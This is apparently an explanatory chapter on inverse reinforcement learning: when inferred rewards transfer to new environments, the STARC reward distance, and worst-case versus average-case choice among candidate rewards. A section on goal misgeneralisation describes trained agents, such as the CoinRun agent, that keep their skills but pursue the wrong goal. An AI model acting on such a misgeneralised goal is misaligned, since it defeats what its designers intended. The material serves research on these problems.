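| Use | What the candidates must agree on | Evidence that can be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator in the same environment | A policy that is best for all of them | The demonstrator's policy |
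| Judging other policies in the same environment | The ranking of all policies | A soft-optimal policy, known exactly |
| Weighing the objective against another cost there | The scale of the reward as well | A soft-optimal policy and its λ |
| Planning in one particular new environment | The best policy in that environment | Often, demonstrations in several environments |
| Planning in any similar environment, under any limits | The reward itself, up to a constant | Several environments, or a restriction on the reward |

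### A jammed door

In the two-room example, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the coin-tossing demonstrator's behavior fits both the flat reward, which gives −0.69 for every action, and the lopsided reward, which gives 9.31 for moving right and −9.69 for moving left.

Now suppose that the door out of the right room jams, so that "move" leaves the demonstrator where it is. With the flat reward, it still chooses each action half the time. With the lopsided reward, both actions lead to the same place but moving earns 9 less reward, so a soft-optimal demonstrator stays with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁹), or 0.9999. The penalty for moving left used to be offset by arriving in a room worth 10, and the jammed door removes that benefit but not the penalty. The demonstrator also becomes reluctant to enter the right room, because it can't get out again, and moves there from the left room on only 17 per cent of steps.

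The feasible set also contains the mirror image of the lopsided reward, which we get by valuing the left room at −10 instead of 10. Moving out of the right room then earns 8.31 and staying earns −0.69, so a demonstrator with this reward pushes at the jammed door 99.99 per cent of the time. So even an observer who has seen unlimited coin tosses can't predict whether the demonstrator will push at the door almost always, almost never or half the time.

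These predictions assume that the demonstrator receives the penalty for trying to move left. If the penalty applies only on arriving in the left room, a failed attempt adds no penalty and the coin tosses continue. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards differ only by shaping that depends on the state actually reached, they rank every possible mixture of trajectories the same way, whatever the transition probabilities. But the observer would still need to know the demonstrator's reward for trying to leave the right room and failing. This never happened while the door worked, so the policy is compatible with any value of that reward.

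### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Comparing two reward tables entry by entry would be misleading, because the flat and lopsided rewards look very different but lead to the same behaviour in the original rooms. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance, called STARC, that measures disagreement about policies in a given environment:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert$$

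The function c removes everything about a reward, apart from its scale, that doesn't affect how it ranks policies. It replaces the reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, measuring size as the square root of the sum of squared values. Dividing the new reward by its size then removes the scale. If c gives zero, the original reward ranks all policies equally, and the zero is left unchanged. The resulting distance between two rewards is 0 when they rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

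For example, take the drinker for whom tea is worth 3, coffee 2 and water 0. With only one state, c subtracts the average, which leaves 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67. A second reward that gives coffee 0 and water 2 still makes tea the best drink, but its distance from the first is 0.65. A host who relied on the second reward and ran out of tea would serve water instead of coffee, and the drinker would lose 2 of the 3 points between the best drink and the worst.

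Skalse and Abate prove that this distance limits how much an observer can lose by trusting the wrong reward. Suppose the inferred reward R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. The loss from switching to π₂, measured by the true reward R₁, then satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \, d(R_1,R_2)\, \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)$$

Here J₁ is the average discounted total under R₁, and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, which says that for some pair of policies the loss is at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

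In the original two rooms, the flat reward, the lopsided reward and its mirror image are all at distance 0 from one another. Once the door jams, the flat reward is at distance 0.5 from each of the other two, which are at distance 1 from each other.

### Small changes and opposite rankings

Two theorems by Skalse and Abate generalize the jammed door example. They apply to optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, some pairs of rewards that fit the original policy have a distance of 1, or as close to 1 as we like, in the new environment. The same holds if the discount factor changes, as long as the choice of action affects where the demonstrator goes next in at least one state. Both results hold for every observed policy and any change, however small.

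They illustrate the first theorem with a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. An agent that tries to go right is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward might give 1 for each landing, while another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal, so both average 1 for trying to go right. If the values for going left are the same with opposite signs, the two rewards lead to identical behaviour. But when the floor dries and every move goes straight, going right is better under the first reward and going left is better under the second.

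Two rewards can favour the same route at one discount factor and different routes at another. Suppose a courier can go to the depot directly or through the post room. One candidate reward gives only 1 for entering the post room. Another gives −179 for entering it and 200 for leaving it one step later. At γ = 0.9, going through the post room is worth −179 + 0.9 × 200 = 1 under the second reward, the same as under the first. At γ = 0.89, it is worth −179 + 0.89 × 200 = −1 under the second reward, so the courier would avoid it.

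But the theorems describe the most extreme pairs in the feasible set, and most of the set's plausible members may still agree. In the post-room example, reversing a preference worth 1 took payments of about 200. If the observer knew that no payment was larger than 10, shaping could change the value of the post room by at most 0.1 when γ fell to 0.89, and the courier would still go there.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyze the worst case. They suggest a more probabilistic version, in which the observer restricts the candidates to a class that probably contains the true reward, such as simple rewards or rewards that are zero almost everywhere. If only one transition carries a reward, for instance, no two candidates differ by shaping, and the theorem about discount factors no longer applies. The theorem about transition probabilities relies on redistribution, so it doesn't apply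 when rewards depend only on the state and the action.

Neither restriction guarantees that a reward will carry over. All the rewards in the two-room example depend only on the state and action, yet two of them are still at distance 1. Simple rewards can also be confused with each other, like those of the courier who wants to reach the depot and the courier who enjoys grass.

### When a reward carries over

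The test by Rolland and colleagues shows in advance whether demonstrations are enough to predict behaviour in a particular new environment. The two rooms fail it because the flat and lopsided rewards produce the same behaviour while the door works, but different behaviour once it jams.

Sometimes the test gives a general answer. Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer who has seen a demonstrator act in one environment at two discount factors can predict its behaviour there at any other discount factor if one action commutes with all the others. Two actions commute if their order doesn't affect where the demonstrator is likely to end up, as with a step right and a step up in an open field. Moves on a walled grid don't quite commute, because a wall can block a step in one order but not in the other. The prediction still worked in their grid experiment, so the condition is sufficient but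 not necessary.

A stronger guarantee would cover many new environments, including those with different constraints. Active constraints, which hold the demonstrator at their limit, make the reward harder to identify. Suppose a rule lets the courier cross the lawn on at most 75 per cent of trips, and the lawn is worth 2 more than the arcade. With λ = 1, the courier would cross on 88 per cent of trips without the rule, but crosses on 75 per cent with it. The observer can conclude only that the lawn's advantage is at least 1.1, because every larger advantage leads to the same behaviour under the rule. Without the rule, advantages in this range would lead the courier to cross on anything from 75 per cent to nearly 100 per cent of trips.

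In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove when a stronger guarantee holds for soft-optimal demonstrators. The recovered rewards all lead to the same behaviour under every setting of the limits, and throughout a range of transition probabilities around the original ones, if and only if each differs from the true reward only by a constant. This is true however narrow the range is. Demonstrations in a single environment never narrow the rewards down this far if there is more than one state and the reward could be anything.

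A restriction on the reward can achieve it, and the observer can check in advance whether the restriction is strong enough. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,\Phi,\; E-\gamma P,\; \Psi\,] = \operatorname{rank}\,\Phi + \operatorname{rank}\,[\,E-\gamma P,\; \Psi\,]$$

The columns of Φ are the features, those of E − γP generate every possible shaping change, and those of Ψ are the costs that the constraints limit. The equation holds when zero is the only reward that can be built both from the features and from shaping and constraint costs, and demonstrations then identify the reward exactly. In the two rooms, a multiple of "being in the right room" passes this test. Adding "being in the left room" as a second feature makes it fail, but only because the behaviour cannot reveal a constant added to the reward, and the guarantee does not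 require knowing that constant.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Programs trained by reward can run into the same ambiguity. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, still dodging the obstacles. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Getting the coin and reaching the end required the same behaviour in every training level, so the agent would have earned the same rewards pursuing either goal.

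The problem can persist even when a few training levels separate the goals. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses little on average if the cheese is rarely elsewhere, so training for a high average score does little to make it learn to seek the cheese. In grid-world experiments that Abdel Sadek and colleagues published in 2025, agents trained on randomly generated levels learned to pursue the wrong goal when levels that separated the goals were rare.

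Some training methods instead look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese does very badly in the rare maze, so these methods are likely to select that maze and train on it more. In the experiments, they were more robust to goal misgeneralisation, although they did not always prevent it. They also require scoring the agent on the true goal during training, which an observer with only demonstrations can't do. The observer can still apply the same principle by choosing the policy whose largest shortfall across all the candidates is smallest.

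### Choosing for the worst candidate

The robust method of Lazzati and Metelli follows this principle. They describe each use of a reward by the options available and a loss function L(r, x), which gives the loss from choosing option x if the true reward is r. For planning in a new environment, the options are policies, and the loss is how far a policy falls short of the best one there. The method then chooses

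$$x^{*} \in \arg\min_{x}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r,x), \qquad I = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r,x^{*})$$

where 𝓡 is the feasible set. The number I is the largest loss the observer could suffer after making the best choice. Lazzati and Metelli call it the *uninformativeness* of the data for that use. The same demonstrations can have an uninformativeness of zero for copying a courier and a large one for predicting where the courier would go if the lawn closed.

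Most reward-learning programs instead pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as true, without estimating how large the resulting error could be. Lazzati and Metelli compare the two approaches in a simulation of a three-lane road. A person values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and the observer estimates how much this person prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, including a demonstration, the rewards that still fitted the feedback gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02.

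The robust estimate is the midpoint of this range, 0.20, and it can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the feasible set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The robust estimate was wrong by only 0.19 in this case, but the range is more useful because it includes both positive and negative numbers, which means the feedback did not determine even which way of steering the person preferred. An observer who reported a single reward would have hidden this.

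The best compromise may not be one of the candidates. If the penalty for crossing lava is either 0 or 100 and the observer has to estimate it, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 50, which matches neither candidate.

The method also needs limits on the size of the rewards. Without them, the feasible set usually contains candidates like those in the post-room example, with arbitrarily large payments, and the worst-case loss in a new environment may be infinite whatever the observer does. Lazzati and Metelli therefore restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, so the result depends partly on a limit that does not come from the demonstrations.

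### Choosing for the average candidate

Later in the same line of work, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes worst-case methods as potentially "overly conservative" and hard to compute. It recommends minimising the average loss over the feasible set instead. Because a policy's total is a sum of rewards, this simplifies to finding the best policy for the average reward, which the paper calls the *centroid*.

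An average requires weights, and a common choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this choice can favour some policies over others. In the two rooms, there are four ways to choose one action for each room. If we draw the four rewards at random from this range with γ = 0.9, "stay in whichever room you are in" is optimal only about 3 per cent of the time, because one room is usually better than the other and it is then best to move there. Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting the values of states and the advantages of actions instead of the rewards. Every policy that the demonstrator might follow then has an equally large feasible set. This balance holds in the original environment but may not hold in a new one.

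With these weights, the centroid for a soft-optimal demonstrator who visits every state is log π(a|s), up to scale and a constant. Each lopsided reward has a mirror image with equal weight, so the shaping cancels out. The centroid for the coin-tossing demonstrator is the flat reward, which seems to give a sensible guess about what the demonstrator will do when the door jams.

For an optimal demonstrator, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 to any other action there. The observer can calculate either version from the demonstrations alone, without knowing how the environment works. In the original environment, planning with the centroid gives a policy that is also optimal for the true reward.

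In a new environment, however, the centroid favours repeating the demonstrated actions, even when they no longer achieve anything. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a grid where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction from before. The resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions, much like a policy designed only to imitate them.

For the courier who crosses the lawn on 71 per cent of trips, the centroid reward at the gate is log 0.71 for the lawn and log 0.29 for the arcade, a difference of 0.9, and every later move has a reward of 0. If the far side of the lawn is fenced off, a soft-optimal agent with this reward still rides onto the grass on 71 per cent of trips and gets no further. Averaging over all possible rewards thus gives the same prediction as assuming that the courier enjoys grass, whereas a courier who wants to reach the depot would take the arcade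 almost every time. An observer who thinks that couriers usually want to deliver parcels should weight the possible rewards accordingly.

### Whether to cross the lava

Suppose a robot has learned from demonstrations on the grid with no lava, and now has to make a trip where the 4-step route crosses lava and the detour takes 6 steps. The robot doesn't know whether lava is banned, and its owner considers breaking a ban as bad as 100 extra steps. The loss is the number of steps in the robot's choice, including any penalty, minus the number for the best choice it could have made.

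| Choice | Cost without a ban | Cost with a ban | Loss without a ban | Loss with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lava | 4 | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Take the detour | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The worst-case loss is 98 for crossing and 2 for the detour, so the robust method takes the detour. The demonstrations have an uninformativeness of 2 for this decision, even though they reveal nothing about the ban. If the robot may choose at random, it can reduce the worst-case loss to 1.96 by crossing on 2 per cent of trips, though an owner who regards a ban as absolute would not allow this.

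To minimise the expected loss, the robot needs a probability p that the ban exists. Crossing has an expected loss of 98p and the detour has an expected loss of 2(1 − p), so crossing is better only if p is below 2 per cent. Planning with the average reward gives the same threshold, because the average penalty for crossing is 100p steps and the detour adds 2 steps.

The demonstrations cannot change p, but observers who put it at 50 and 90 per cent will both send the robot on the detour, so their disagreement doesn't affect this decision. If the detour took 60 extra steps, crossing would be better for any p below 60 per cent, and the two observers would choose differently.

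The same calculation shows whether more evidence is worth collecting. Suppose p starts at 50 per cent and the observer asks someone who answers such questions correctly nine times out of ten. If that person says crossing is allowed, p falls to 10 per cent, and the robot should still take the detour. If a second, equally reliable person independently gives the same answer, p falls to 1.2 per cent, and the robot should cross. Asking one person is therefore worthwhile only if the observer is prepared to ask another.

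All these thresholds depend on the figure of 100, which did not come from the demonstrations either. If breaking the ban were as bad as 10,000 steps, the robot should cross only if p was below 0.02 per cent. If the ban must be obeyed however many steps that takes, no finite figure is high enough, and the robot should take the detour unless it is certain that there is no ban.

### The charge of over-caution

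An owner who thinks a ban very unlikely may find the robust method's detour too cautious. If p is 0.1 per cent, the robot wastes 2 steps on almost every trip to avoid an expected penalty of 0.1. Over many such decisions, the worst-case rule gives up a lot of performance to guard against candidates that nobody considers likely.

Lazzati and Metelli justify the rule by assuming that the observer knows only which rewards are possible, not how probable each one is. If the observer has good grounds for a probability, such as a record of similar demonstrators, ignoring it discards evidence. But a probability invented to make the calculation possible can be worse than none, because the decision to cross depends on whether p is above or below 2 per cent, and few people can tell by intuition whether a probability is 1 or 3 per cent.

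Minimising the worst-case loss can also lead to a risky choice. In the earlier example, where the detour takes 60 extra steps, crossing the lava has a loss of 40 if the ban exists, and the detour has a loss of 60 if it doesn't. Even if the ban is 99 per cent certain, the robust method selects crossing, because it ignores how likely each loss is. Minimising the expected loss would select the detour, as would minimising the worst-case total cost, which is 104 for crossing and 64 for the detour. Anyone who uses a worst-case rule for safety should therefore check whether it measures total cost or the shortfall from the best choice.

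Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, combines probabilistic inference with worst-case planning. It starts from a reward that a person wrote down instead of from demonstrations. The robot treats this reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. If none of those environments contained lava, the written reward is not good evidence about lava, whatever number it assigns. The robot samples possible true rewards that would explain the designer's choice and plans for the worst of them. In the paper's grid experiments, the robot avoided lava that the designer had not anticipated. It would also avoid unfamiliar ground that was harmless or even valuable, so this method can be too cautious as well.

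The robot could also stay within mixtures of demonstrated behaviour, the method Lindner, Chen and colleagues proposed for safety constraints. This method doesn't require the probability of a ban or the size of the penalty. If "steps on lava" is one of the measured features and no demonstration includes any, every mixture averages zero steps on lava, so the robot must take the detour, even if it is 1,000 steps long. If there were no detour, the robot could not make the trip.

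When the worst-case loss is unacceptably large, Lazzati and Metelli propose collecting more feedback or, if none is available, accepting a weaker guarantee. Even when the robot has two routes, caution alone may not be enough to choose well between them. Suppose the detour crosses gravel, which was also missing from the demonstrations and so might also be forbidden. The worst-case cost is then 104 for the lava route and 106 for the gravel route, which is two steps longer, so a robot that minimises worst-case cost would cross the lava. Most people would choose the gravel because they think a ban on gravel is much less likely than a ban on lava. The robot can make the same choice only if somebody gives it those probabilities or tells it the rules.
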